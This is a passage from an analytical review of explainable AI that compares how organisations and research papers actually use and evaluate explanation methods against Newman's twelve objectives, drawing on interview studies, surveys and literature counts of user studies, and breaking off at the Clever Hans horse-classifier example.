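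In another survey, Hashemi and colleagues propose a function that takes a user and the properties the user wants in an explanation, and returns a suitable method. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) draws on more than 50 earlier surveys to classify methods by traits, such as whether a method needs access to the model's internals and whether it explains one output or the whole model. It leaves out the analysis of particular uses, though Schwalbe and Finzel consider this essential to choosing a method. A lender could use the taxonomy to learn that a counterfactual method works without access to the model's parameters, but not to find out whether the applicant needs a counterfactual.

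### The method families against Newman's objectives

The table below rates the six families against Newman's twelve objectives. The ratings are the author's judgement, based on what each method computes rather than on tests. "Direct" means the output itself addresses the objective for someone able to read it. "Partly" means it helps but needs other information, and "little" means it adds almost nothing alone. For "promote trust", the ratings concern justified confidence.

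Most of the direct ratings fall under engineering, which is consistent with Newman, although control and discovery rate at least as well as the two objectives she puts first. No governance objective has a direct rating, and each depends on something outside the model, such as outcomes across groups, a legal standard or an institution that will hear an appeal.

| Objective | Feature attribution | Counterfactuals | Training examples | Concepts and sparse autoencoders | Circuit analysis | Written explanations |
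|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | | | | | | |
| Ensure efficacy | Direct | Partly | Partly | Direct | Partly | Little |
| Improve control | Partly | Direct | Partly | Partly | Direct | Little |
| Improve performance | Partly | Partly | Direct | Partly | Partly | Little |
| Discover information | Partly | Little | Little | Direct | Direct | Little |
| **Deployment** | | | | | | |
| Explain its rationale | Direct | Partly | Little | Partly | Partly | Partly |
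| Characterise strengths and weaknesses | Little | Partly | Partly | Partly | Little | Little |
| Inform future expectations | Partly | Partly | Little | Little | Partly | Little |
| Promote human-machine cooperation | Partly | Partly | Little | Little | Little | Partly |
| **Governance** | | | | | | |
| Promote trust | Partly | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Protect against bias | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Little |
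| Follow regulations and policies | Partly | Partly | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Enable human agency | Partly | Partly | Little | Little | Little | Little |

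## What do organisations use explanations for?

Newman's account of practice relies heavily on interviews that Bhatt and colleagues published in January 2020. As far as they knew, nobody had previously studied how organisations use explanation methods with working models. They interviewed two groups. The first was about twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, led these hour-long interviews and asked what made models hard to deploy and whether explanations would help. The researchers asked the second group, roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations, which types of explanation they used, for which audience and in what context.

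### What data scientists wanted and what organisations did

The data scientists without explanation tools hoped such tools would help them debug models, monitor them, justify decisions to customers and pass audits. Most struggled to work out why a model performed badly on certain inputs, or which features it could do without. One had 60 features and suspected that five might work equally well. Several worried that incoming data would drift away from the training data, and one organisation wanted to know whether its model depended on the drifting features. Companies whose models make decisions about customers wanted to give those customers reasons, for instance when justifying an underwriting decision or answering a complaint. Financial firms wanted help with the internal audit that each model must pass, which can include testing whether a small change in the input causes an unexpectedly large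 change in the output.

These data scientists hoped to use explanations for engineering work, such as debugging and monitoring, and also to give reasons to customers and evidence to auditors. The last two uses go well beyond Newman's engineering objectives.

Organisations that already used explanations used them more narrowly. Machine learning engineers were the most common audience, followed by domain experts such as loan officers. Feature attribution was by far the most common technique, usually in the form of Shapley values. Over half of the organisations favoured influence functions for tracing outputs to training examples, but only one had deployed them. Nobody reported deploying a global method, although some had studied such methods in research. Bhatt and colleagues describe eight examples:

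| Sector | Model's task | Technique | Audience | How the organisation compares explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Predict loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers | Completeness |
| Insurance | Assess risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts | Completeness |
| Content moderation | Flag malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators | Completeness |
| Finance | Distribute cash | Feature attribution | Engineers | Sensitivity |
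| Facial recognition | Detect smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers | Faithfulness |
| Content moderation | Classify sentiment | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers | Distance |
| Healthcare | Check Medicare applications | Counterfactuals | Engineers | Distance |
| Content moderation | Detect objects | Adversarial examples | Quality-assurance engineers | Distance |

Five of the eight serve engineers, three serve domain experts and none serves the person a decision is about.

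The three cases for domain experts complicate the claim that XAI neglects users. Loan officers and content moderators are end users. Bhatt and colleagues also use the term that way, but their summary refers to "end users affected by the model", who rarely received explanations. On this evidence, organisations neglect affected people almost completely and professional users only in part. Risk analysts are a mixed case because at some financial institutions they review Shapley values before release to check that the model uses the features a person would, which is much the same check an engineer makes.

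The last column of the table supports Newman better than the count of audiences does. An attribution is complete if the contributions add up to the gap between the model's output and a baseline. Sensitivity is how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and distance is how far an input has to move before the output changes. None of these criteria measures whether the audience understood the explanation or made better decisions with it. A loan officer could receive a complete attribution and still not know when to overrule the model.

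The company with the smile detector illustrates how explanations serve efficacy. It also trained a detector for raised cheeks, using the same images with different labels. The cheek detector relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. Such a model might do well on test images but fail on a driver who squints. To detect drowsiness, the company instead trained separate networks for signs such as yawning and closed eyes, then fitted a simple model to their results to make it obvious which signs mattered. Other organisations pursued performance more directly, using explanation methods to improve the language and image models that moderate their content.

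Some organisations wanted to reach affected people but had not yet done so. The healthcare organisation used counterfactuals to find errors in applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, and hoped to tell applicants how to correct them. Yet Bhatt and colleagues list engineers as the audience, since engineers could also use the counterfactuals to compare how robust different models were. Their account of lending is less clear, because they write that customer support staff can use Shapley values to tell people what went into a loan decision, but that customers still do not see these values as reasons for the decision. The company that supplied the values hoped that customers eventually would.

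### How far the first interviews generalise

Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they had probably thought about transparency more than the average company. If even they rarely explained decisions to the people affected, other companies are unlikely to have done so more often, unless the law required it.

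The choice of interviewees may have led the study to undercount explanations given to customers. About half of the interviewees were research scientists or engineers, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. Engineers know most about the explanations they use themselves. A bank's complaints department might have described letters to customers that its data scientists had never seen. About half of the organisations were academic or non-profit, so the sample is weaker evidence about commercial practice than its size suggests.

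Bhatt and colleagues studied only explanations of single predictions, which they considered the most relevant to end users. This left out model documentation and dashboards, some of which may have served managers or regulators. They also chose the eight examples as illustrations, so five out of eight is not an estimate of how often engineers are the audience. The study predates the widespread use of large language models, whose outputs are much harder to attribute to a few features.

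### Techniques in later studies

Later researchers have mostly studied narrower groups. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024. All of them worked on explaining language-processing models, ten in industry and five at universities. Every interviewee used LIME or SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP, and six also used gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients. Most of their models classified text, for instance to detect hate speech or match CVs to jobs, so even these fairly recent interviews provide little evidence about chatbots.

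Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they used an explanation method. Feature attribution was again the most common, at 70.6 per cent, although respondents named 16 different techniques within that class. Concept-based explanations followed at 29.4 per cent, counterfactuals at 26.5 per cent and explanations based on language models at 23.5 per cent. Only 11.8 per cent had used mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Respondents could choose several methods, and many seem to have added newer ones while still using attribution.

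The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) ran a larger survey, published as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three quarters of the firms surveyed already used AI. Of those, 81 per cent used an explanation method, according to *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. That is about 70 firms, based on the sample of 118 given in Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

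Feature importance and Shapley values were the most popular methods. Stephenson Harwood describe feature importance as a general ranking of features, which suggests a global method, a kind that nobody in the 2020 interviews had deployed. Such a ranking can help a firm check a model but cannot explain why the firm rejected a particular customer. According to Finextra, nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, so an explanation method evidently does not guarantee understanding even inside the firm. The survey is good evidence that explanation methods are now common in one regulated industry, but the adoption figure does not show who reads the explanations, which matters because 55 per cent of the AI uses involved some automated decision-making.

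*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the *Los Angeles Times* and *Der Spiegel*. Seven of the nine personalised their news recommendations to some extent, but none reported using explainability algorithms for any purpose. However, one interviewee who was asked about feature attribution thought the engineers on the team "probably use everything", and nobody established whether they did.

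### Trust as a stated goal

Bhatt and colleagues mainly reported who received explanations. Dhaini and colleagues asked 15 interviewees why they wanted explanations, and sorted the answers under Adadi and Berrada's four reasons. Thirteen interviewees gave at least one reason that the researchers classed as justification, and nine gave only reasons of that kind. Five mentioned control, one mentioned improvement and nobody mentioned discovery.

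If justification means checking for errors, as it does for Newman, the interviews strongly confirm one of her two leading objectives. But interviewees mostly talked about other people's confidence, citing user trust, stakeholder acceptance and regulatory compliance, all of which Newman puts under governance. One data scientist wanted explanations that would "remove the blockage" to adopting AI, because doctors and patients were afraid of models whose outputs were not explained. An explanation meant to reassure clients may help sell a model without helping them judge it.

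The classification also understates how common engineering reasons are. Dhaini and colleagues describe debugging as another common motive and cite three interviewees, but they had classed those interviewees' answers only as justification. They put debugging in the "control" category, although several interviewees debugged models to improve them. If these answers were counted as engineering, engineering reasons would be nearly as common as trust.

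The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues offers a similar mixture. Respondents could choose more than one goal and more than one audience:

| Question | Answer | Share of 34 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Understand patterns in data | 58.8% |
| Goal | Enhance trust | 58.8% |
| Goal | Debug or improve a model | 52.9% |
| Goal | Comply with regulations | 8.8% |
| Audience | Machine learning researchers and practitioners | 61.8% |
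| Audience | Experts in other fields | 50.0% |
| Audience | Non-experts | 29.4% |

Machine learning specialists are still the most common audience, as in 2020, but domain experts are close behind. Debugging and model improvement, which correspond to Newman's "improve performance", rank slightly below finding patterns in data. She calls this discovering information and does not place it among the leading objectives. The results therefore fit her broad claim about engineering better than her choice of two objectives within it. The survey's list of goals does not include helping someone contest a decision, so it does not measure how often explanations are used for that.

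Twenty of the 34 respondents wanted to enhance trust, which seems to count against Newman, but most of them had little evidence that their explanations deserved trust. Only four of the 34 used a user study to evaluate whether their explanations were correct, so at least 16 of the 20 did not. Fifteen compared explanations with expert knowledge, and eight did not evaluate correctness at all. Five of those eight assumed that the explanations were right because they matched expectations.

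The survey is limited evidence about organisations because 24 of the 34 respondents were academics and only six worked in industry. That probably helps explain the interest in patterns in data, a natural aim for scientists, and the lack of interest in regulation.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reported separately on another nine people who had used only interpretable models. Seven intended their explanations for experts in other fields and five for machine learning specialists, whereas the main group more often intended them for machine learning specialists. Nine people are too few to establish a difference, but engineers may be the usual audience partly because researchers study post-hoc methods, and people who need to explain a model to a doctor or a biologist may choose an interpretable one from the start.

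In the main group, 44.1 per cent of respondents said that the method had helped significantly with their goals, and another 32.4 per cent said that it had helped moderately. Of the 15 people whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, 11 said that their methods were not sufficient for their goals, which is compatible with the survey because a tool can help without being enough. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. Either way, the survey results fit poorly with their opening claim that explanations rarely influence work in practice.

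### Regulators and business users in finance

Compliance matters far more to banks than to the survey's respondents, few of whom mentioned it. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025. Half worked at commercial banks, and most of the others for AI vendors or consultancies. The interviewees ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed by importance, then defended their rankings. Evite and colleagues used the rankings to start a discussion and did not analyse them statistically, so their conclusions depend on the reasons the interviewees gave.

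Most interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that a system had to meet before anything else mattered. Some who ranked compliance low did so because they took it for granted. A consultant who certifies AI systems said a financial firm would not get approval for an AI system without explainability, and a manager at an AI vendor said explanations were "for the regulator mostly". An interviewee in a market with weaker regulation rarely heard regulators ask how a model worked.

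These interviews are the clearest evidence against a simple reading of Newman because they show organisations using explanations for one of her governance objectives. Most of the sample worked in Europe, where financial regulation is strict, so the finding may not hold elsewhere. It also concerns a limited form of governance, since a bank can satisfy its supervisor with an explanation that customers never see and so cannot use to challenge a decision.

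Finance professionals also needed explanations for colleagues who had not built the models. One interviewee had developed a credit-scoring model from unusual data such as app logins and cash-machine use, and had to defend it to his bank's business team. He showed them SHAP plots, which the data scientists could read unaided but the business team could not follow because they were used to regression coefficients. He then sorted the features by hand into those whose effect was linear, inverse or complex, and the business team could work with that. The bank later expanded its credit card base by 40 per cent.

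Other interviewees have tried to automate the translation. The manager who mentioned regulators used language models to turn Shapley values into readable text, although another vendor's representative stressed that someone must constantly check the results by hand. The consultant who certifies systems described explanations that vary with the reader. An end user might be told only that the answer is no because the balance is too low, while a developer or auditor who traces the decision back through earlier steps gets more technical detail. So at least some firms plan explanations for end users, even if the most detailed ones go to specialists.

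Generative AI has changed what finance professionals ask for. One project manager working on a bank's internal question-answering assistant wanted assurance that an answer "really, really comes from the source", and his team used automated tools to compare outputs with the original documents. This check serves efficacy without explaining the model's computation. As banks use more language models, they may use tools that are not explanation methods in the usual sense to meet some of the needs that Bhatt and colleagues recorded.

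### Editors and readers in news organisations

In the newsrooms that Kareem and colleagues studied, engineers debugged their recommendation systems mostly by hand. One checked the recommendations for a few selected users. Another looked at a user's reading history and at what the most similar users were reading. A third converted all the system's scores to a scale from 0 to 1, so that colleagues in IT could tell a high score from a low one. Several plotted articles on a map that placed similar texts close together, and one noticed that sports articles formed a clear cluster while the rest were scattered.

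These engineers had the same objectives as those in the 2020 interviews but pursued them without explanation algorithms, so engineers have not adopted XAI everywhere. This is consistent with Newman's claim, which concerns the objectives that the methods serve best. But the news interviews suggest that in some industries the methods are of little use to anyone.

The limited transparency work mostly served editors. Interviewees at three organisations described internal dashboards or similar tools. One team used them to show editors which features the model relied on and why an article they had expected to do well had not attracted young readers. Another showed editors planned recommendations so that they could spot inappropriate pairings. Its system had once made such a pairing, linking a report of arson at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. At the third organisation,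 a product specialist used a dashboard to prove to colleagues that the system was not doing what they had asked.

The editors are non-engineers responsible for what the organisation publishes, and the dashboards gave them a way to check whether the recommendations reflected its values. This is closer to Newman's governance objectives than to engineering, though the oversight stays within the organisation. The dashboards mostly showed what the system recommended, and only occasionally why.

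Readers received very little explanation. One organisation labelled some recommendations with generic reasons, such as the reader's area, and another was considering a section headed "because you read". Others were sceptical or had different priorities. Kareem and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Hannes Cools, who conducted 22 interviews at the BBC and found that teams interpreted its formal commitments to explainability differently. A written transparency policy is therefore weak evidence that anyone outside an organisation receives explanations.

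The interviews in finance and news suggest that Newman's contrast between engineers and everyone else is slightly inaccurate. Supervisors, business teams and editors all receive explanations or something similar. Most of them are not engineers, but they work for the organisation or have legal power over it. Customers and readers do neither, and there is little evidence from either 2020 or 2026 that they receive explanations. However, the evidence comes almost entirely from people inside organisations, and a survey of rejected applicants could reveal explanations that engineers and managers do not know about.

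### What software providers think their users want

Organisations that do explain outputs to outside users may misjudge what those users need. Girmay and Möhrle (2025), in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, tested this with an imaginary system that warns dairy farmers when a cow is at risk of mastitis, an udder infection. They compared answers from 13 software providers with earlier answers from 14 farmers. Both groups saw the same four explanation formats: a short text, a set of rules about healthy ranges, a comparison with the rest of the herd, and a chart of each cow's measurements over time.

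Six providers thought that rules would suit farmers best, and only one chose the herd comparison. Two of the six said that rules were both the clearest format and the easiest to implement. The farmers had no overall favourite. They found the rules very easy to understand, but many preferred the chart for choosing a treatment, and many liked the herd comparison. The providers had rated the chart hardest to understand. Some providers assumed that farmers wanted as little information as possible, but one farmer complained that the text was not detailed enough.

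The study had few participants and no real system, so it cannot show how common such misjudgements are. Several farmers suggested offering more than one format and letting the user switch between them, which would make the misjudgements less harmful.

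## What do research papers on explainability aim at and test?

Organisations mostly choose from methods that researchers have published, so researchers' aims limit what engineers, users and affected people can get. A research paper may only name an objective, usually in the introduction. It may also present a method designed for that objective, or test whether the method achieves it.

Researchers can name an objective, design a method for it, and test whether the method achieves it. If they write that a counterfactual method will help rejected loan applicants get credit, they have named recourse as an objective. If the method never suggests a change that an applicant cannot make, such as being younger, they have also designed for recourse. To test it, they would have to give the explanations to applicants and find out whether more of them later got a loan. Literature reviews rarely distinguish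 among these three steps, and counting named objectives can make the field look much more attentive to users than counting tests does.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by who takes part and how closely the task resembles the real one. It starts from the rule that an evaluation should match what the researchers claim to have contributed.

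In an application-grounded evaluation, the explanation's intended users carry out the real task, or part of it. If a method is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients. The researchers then measure the result, for example whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations that people write for one another, since a method may help and still do worse than a colleague's note.

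A human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. In a forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In a counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change for the output to be different. With the three-feature loan model, participants could see the feature contributions for several applicants and then guess the score of a new one. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find than loan officers, and such tests suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time. But correct predictions by lay participants do not show that a loan officer would know when to overrule the model.

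A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It relies on a proxy that a computer can calculate, such as the number of features an explanation mentions, and that is assumed to track the explanation's quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the type of explanation. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments would be unethical. A paper showing that its explanations are shorter than another method's has not shown that they are better unless someone has checked that shorter explanations help.

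Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to connect the levels. They imagined a large table of real tasks and methods, in which each cell would record how well a method worked for a task. Researchers could then search the table for the features of tasks and methods that matter, and use these to choose less demanding tests. They acknowledged that filling the table would take substantial resources. In 2026 Moshkovitz and colleagues still described a "phantom" category of metrics that are mathematically precise but have no practical meaning. They proposed treating a property such as stability as a hypothesis about what helps with a given task, and testing it on the people who do the task.

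Newman's engineering objectives also need tests with human participants. To learn whether an attribution helps engineers ensure efficacy, researchers would have to watch engineers look for errors with and without it. A shortage of human studies therefore leaves the value of explanations to engineers partly untested, and does not by itself show that the field favours engineers. Improving performance is easier to test without participants, because researchers can change a model in response to an explanation and measure its accuracy again.

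### What the automatic tests measure

The most common automatic tests measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. One of them deletes features in order of their supposed importance and records how fast the output changes. For the rejected loan applicant, Shapley values rank late payments first, then her district, then income. Replacing these features with average values in that order raises her score from 0.40 to 0.50, then 0.56, then 0.60. If an explanation wrongly ranked income first and late payments last, her score would rise to 0.44, then 0.50, then 0.60. The faster rise under the first ranking is evidence that it is more faithful.

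*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) describes many ways to test explanations. In one, researchers randomise the model's parameters and compute the explanation again. An explanation that stays the same cannot reflect what the model learned, although one that changes may still be wrong. Researchers can also train a model on artificial data for which they know the right reasons, and check whether the explanation matches them.

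Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness (their term for faithfulness), coherence (agreement with what people already know or believe) and context (relevance to the user's needs). Correctness and coherence can conflict, because a faithful explanation of a flawed model may look wrong to an expert.

The review by Nauta and colleagues covers 361 papers that introduce, apply or evaluate explanation methods. Most of those that introduce a method and evaluate its explanations quantitatively measure only one or two of the twelve properties, and coherence is one of the two measured most often. The review's list of automatic tests cites about 60 papers that test for coherence by comparing explanations with domain knowledge, such as a human annotator's marks on an image. It cites only four that test for context, which is whether an explanation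 suits the person who will receive it. Two of these measure how hard it would be for a person to act on a counterfactual, and two simulate users with artificial data. User studies, which the review treats separately, may cover some of the same ground.

### How many papers involve people

Nauta and colleagues made a narrower count, covering only papers that introduce an explanation method. They examined the 312 that appeared at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 with a word such as "explain" or "interpretable" in the title. A third of these papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing. Fifty-eight per cent evaluated the explanations quantitatively, and 22 per cent included a user study.

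Domain experts took part in 23 per cent of those user studies, so only about 5 per cent of all the papers, or roughly 16, tested a method on experts in an application. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) lists the 23 per cent beside the other percentages as though it were a share of all papers, which makes expert testing look four to five times as common as it was.

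Over the period, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly. The share with a user study stayed at around 20 per cent. Researchers became more rigorous, but mainly by using tests that need no participants.

Moshkovitz and colleagues provide more recent figures from 617 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. They describe the period as 2023 to 2024, although their results include the 2025 edition of ICLR. They searched abstracts for words such as "interpretability", then had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash pick out the relevant papers and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The answers record what each paper claims, without assessing whether the work was sound.

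| What the paper claims | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Demonstrates a concrete downstream impact | 76% |
| Compares its method with existing ones | 74% |
| Tests faithfulness | 56% |
| Proposes a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Formally defines explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| Conducts a user study | 11% |

Faithfulness tests are five times as common as user studies. They serve both engineers and applicants who want to dispute a decision, since both need an explanation that reflects what the model did. Few papers give formal definitions, however. If researchers don't state precisely what their explanation should achieve, nobody can tell from a test whether the explanation succeeds for an engineer, an applicant or anyone else.

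To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 of its more than 12,000 questions by hand, chosen at random, and agreed with it on 22 (88 per cent). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly lie anywhere between about 70 and 96 per cent. Errors also distort the figures for rare features more than those for common ones. If the model had wrongly reported a user study in one of every 20 papers without one, nearly half of the 11 per cent of papers it counted as having one would be false positives. That share stayed between 9 and 11 per cent at all six conference editions, but a consistent error would also produce a stable figure. The general ordering, with new methods far ahead of user studies, is much more reliable than the exact percentages.

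The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 also contained a phrase that suggested human testing, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people read each of these and discarded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 had tested explanations on people, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

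### Why the shares differ so much

Between them, the three reviews put the share of papers with human studies at anything from under 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent:

| Review | Papers counted | Where they appeared | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce an explanation method | Twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 mainly about explainability | Three machine learning conferences, 2023–2025 | 11% |
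| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with XAI terms in the title or abstract | Scopus database | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues | 237 of these that also mention human testing | Scopus database | 54% |

The last two rows describe the same 128 studies, which make up 0.7 per cent of the 18,254 papers that mention explainable AI and 54 per cent of those that also mention human testing. The most important figure is how many papers test their claim to help people, as a share of those that make it, and neither percentage measures this. Many of the 18,254 papers probably apply a well-known method to, say, medical data and mention it in the abstract. Suh and colleagues accept that some work, such as using explanations for scientific discovery, may not need a broad human evaluation, but they think such cases are a small minority.

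Their search also misses human studies. It covers only titles and abstracts, so it misses any study that the abstract does not mention in the right words. It also omits the phrase "user study", probably the most common name for such a test, so an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 doctors" would match only if it also used one of the other phrases. The figure of 0.7 per cent is therefore a minimum, and the claim in the paper's title is stronger than the search can support. Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent. That seems a fair defence of their main point, since 7 per cent of such a broad literature would still be low.

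The gap between 22 and 11 per cent is harder to explain. The choice of venues accounts for at least part of it, though there may also have been a real decline. Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their procedure to the 2025 editions of CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing), and found user studies in 19 and 20 per cent of papers respectively. Both conferences were among the twelve that Nauta and colleagues covered. The CVPR figure may rest on very few papers, however. Moshkovitz and colleagues identified 79 relevant CVPR papers, but most of the percentages they report for CVPR, including the 19 per cent, fit a total of 26. If that was the total, only five papers had a user study.

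The search terms matter too, since a paper with "explain" in its title is probably more concerned with explanation than one that mentions interpretability in its abstract. The subject has also changed. Thirty-one per cent of the 617 papers were mainly about concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and 19 per cent about mechanistic interpretability, compared with 18 per cent about feature attribution. Many researchers in the newer areas study neural networks simply to understand them. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt this work from their criticism, which concerns methods claimed to be useful to stakeholders, but their 11 per cent figure includes it.

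The three shares don't reflect the quality of the human studies. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Many used students to test explanations meant for professionals such as doctors or pilots. Some asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously poor alternative. These papers count as having tested their explanations on people, but they provide almost no evidence of whether anyone could use them.

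### The objectives that papers name

A count of user studies shows how researchers tested their methods but gives little information about their objectives, so some reviewers record the aims that papers state.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* sorts 24 papers by objective, allowing more than one for each. Twenty papers aimed at improvement, six at accountability, three at understanding, two at fairness, two at transparency and one at credibility. At first glance, this supports Newman more strongly than any other count of objectives, since she considers improving a model one of the two best-represented objectives.

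"Improvement" had several meanings. Some researchers used explanations to make a model work better, while others offered tools that might help someone do so later. Still others considered the explanation itself an improvement because rival models did not provide one. In that last sense, almost any paper on explainability aims at improvement. The reviewers also inferred some objectives that the papers did not state.

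Software engineering is also unusual in that the end users are engineers. Eleven of the 24 papers concern defect prediction, where a model flags files that are likely to contain bugs. Several research teams used explanations to point programmers to the suspicious lines within a file. In the review, this counts as an improvement in the model's precision, but it helps the programmer just as much. The engineers who build the predictor and the programmers who use it may have similar training but want different things from it. According to the review, explanations in this field mostly suit developers, and managers and other less technical readers could follow few of them.

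Explainability has a different mix of aims in remote sensing, the study of the Earth from satellite and aerial images. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons to explain models in this field, including gaining scientific insight, discovering biases, ensuring trustworthiness and fairness in policy decisions, and debugging. Scientific insight is a natural aim because researchers often do not fully understand the systems they observe, such as weather or ecosystems. A climate scientist who learns about rainfall from a model is not engineering the model, although Newman classes this aim as a form of engineering called discovering information.

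Höhl and colleagues also report an earlier review by Leluschko and Tholen, which found that stakeholders other than developers were underrepresented even in work on human-centred XAI in remote sensing. This agrees with Newman. Satellite images can inform decisions about people who never see the model, for instance when researchers use them to estimate poverty.

In the analysis of 617 machine learning papers, three quarters claimed to show a concrete downstream impact of their explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to judge this, and their question gave debugging, better performance and the detection of spurious correlations as examples, all of which an engineer would want. The result suggests that most researchers try to show that their methods are useful for something, and that engineering uses are prominent. The share of engineering uses is unknown, because the model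 recorded only yes or no and could have counted other kinds of impact.

Engineering goals are more prominent in these counts than in the general survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, where the most common goal was to inform people in a way that helps them decide. The difference may come from the fields under review, but it also comes from how reviewers label objectives. Reviewers can call the same heatmap informative, transparent or an improvement, so any ranking of objectives depends heavily on who labels them.

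### Differences between research communities

Two of the three counts of human studies, those by Nauta and colleagues and by Moshkovitz and colleagues, left out conferences on human-computer interaction. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common there. Suh and colleagues searched a database without this restriction, but left comparing human-centred and AI conferences to future work. The low shares of human studies are therefore good evidence about the communities that invent most explanation methods, but weaker evidence about research on explanations as a whole.

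The communities that build explanation methods also differ in how they evaluate them. In language processing, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that researchers rarely do application-grounded evaluations, which take a long time and apply to only one use. This is compatible with the 20 per cent of ACL papers that claimed a user study, because that figure would include studies with lay people on simplified tasks.

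Researchers who do work with users have studied a wide range of people. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* covers studies with clinicians and diabetic patients, and experiments on how explanations affect how fair people think bail and reoffending predictions are. One team interviewed Instagram users blocked by the platform's algorithm about what explanation they needed. These users are affected people in the strict sense, a group that the organisations in the 2020 interviews hardly ever reached.

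Much of this research is not yet close to real use. The overview classes 69 per cent of its studies as concept-driven, meaning that they test an idea about explanations in general, and only 7 per cent as driven by a particular domain. The concept-driven studies usually present fictional scenarios to stand-ins for the real users, often recruited through online panels. Most are what Doshi-Velez and Kim call human-grounded. They can show whether people understand a type of explanation, but not whether a loan officer would use it well at work.

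Research on recommender systems is another exception to the neglect of users. Researchers in this area routinely name end users as the audience and design explanations for them, because the person who receives a film or news suggestion is the obvious audience for an explanation of it. The overview describes studies of explanations in recommenders for news, music, products and scientific papers. In some of these studies, people used a working application with the explanations built in.

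Research papers on explainability test their aims much less regularly than they state them. A review by Nunes and Jannach, which Nauta and colleagues class among those concerned with recommender systems, covered 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 that presented an explanation technique or tool. Only 21 per cent of the studies contained any evaluation beyond toy examples.

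## Do explanations make models work better?

Engineers are the most common audience for explanations, but that doesn't show explanations help them. Newman's two leading objectives, efficacy and performance, need different tests. An explanation serves efficacy if it leads someone to notice a fault they would otherwise have missed. It serves performance if a change based on it improves the model more than a simpler change would have.

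### The copyright tag

The best-known success for efficacy involves a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that turns small patches of an image into statistics and passes them to a linear classifier.

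Average precision is high when a classifier ranks pictures containing an object above the rest. Across all 20 kinds of object, the deep network averaged 72.1 per cent and the older Fisher vector classifier 60.0, but for horses they scored 81.6 and 80.5. Anyone reading these results would have concluded that the Fisher vector classifier was weaker overall but good at recognising horses.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a classifier's output score back through its calculations to the pixels:

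Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ

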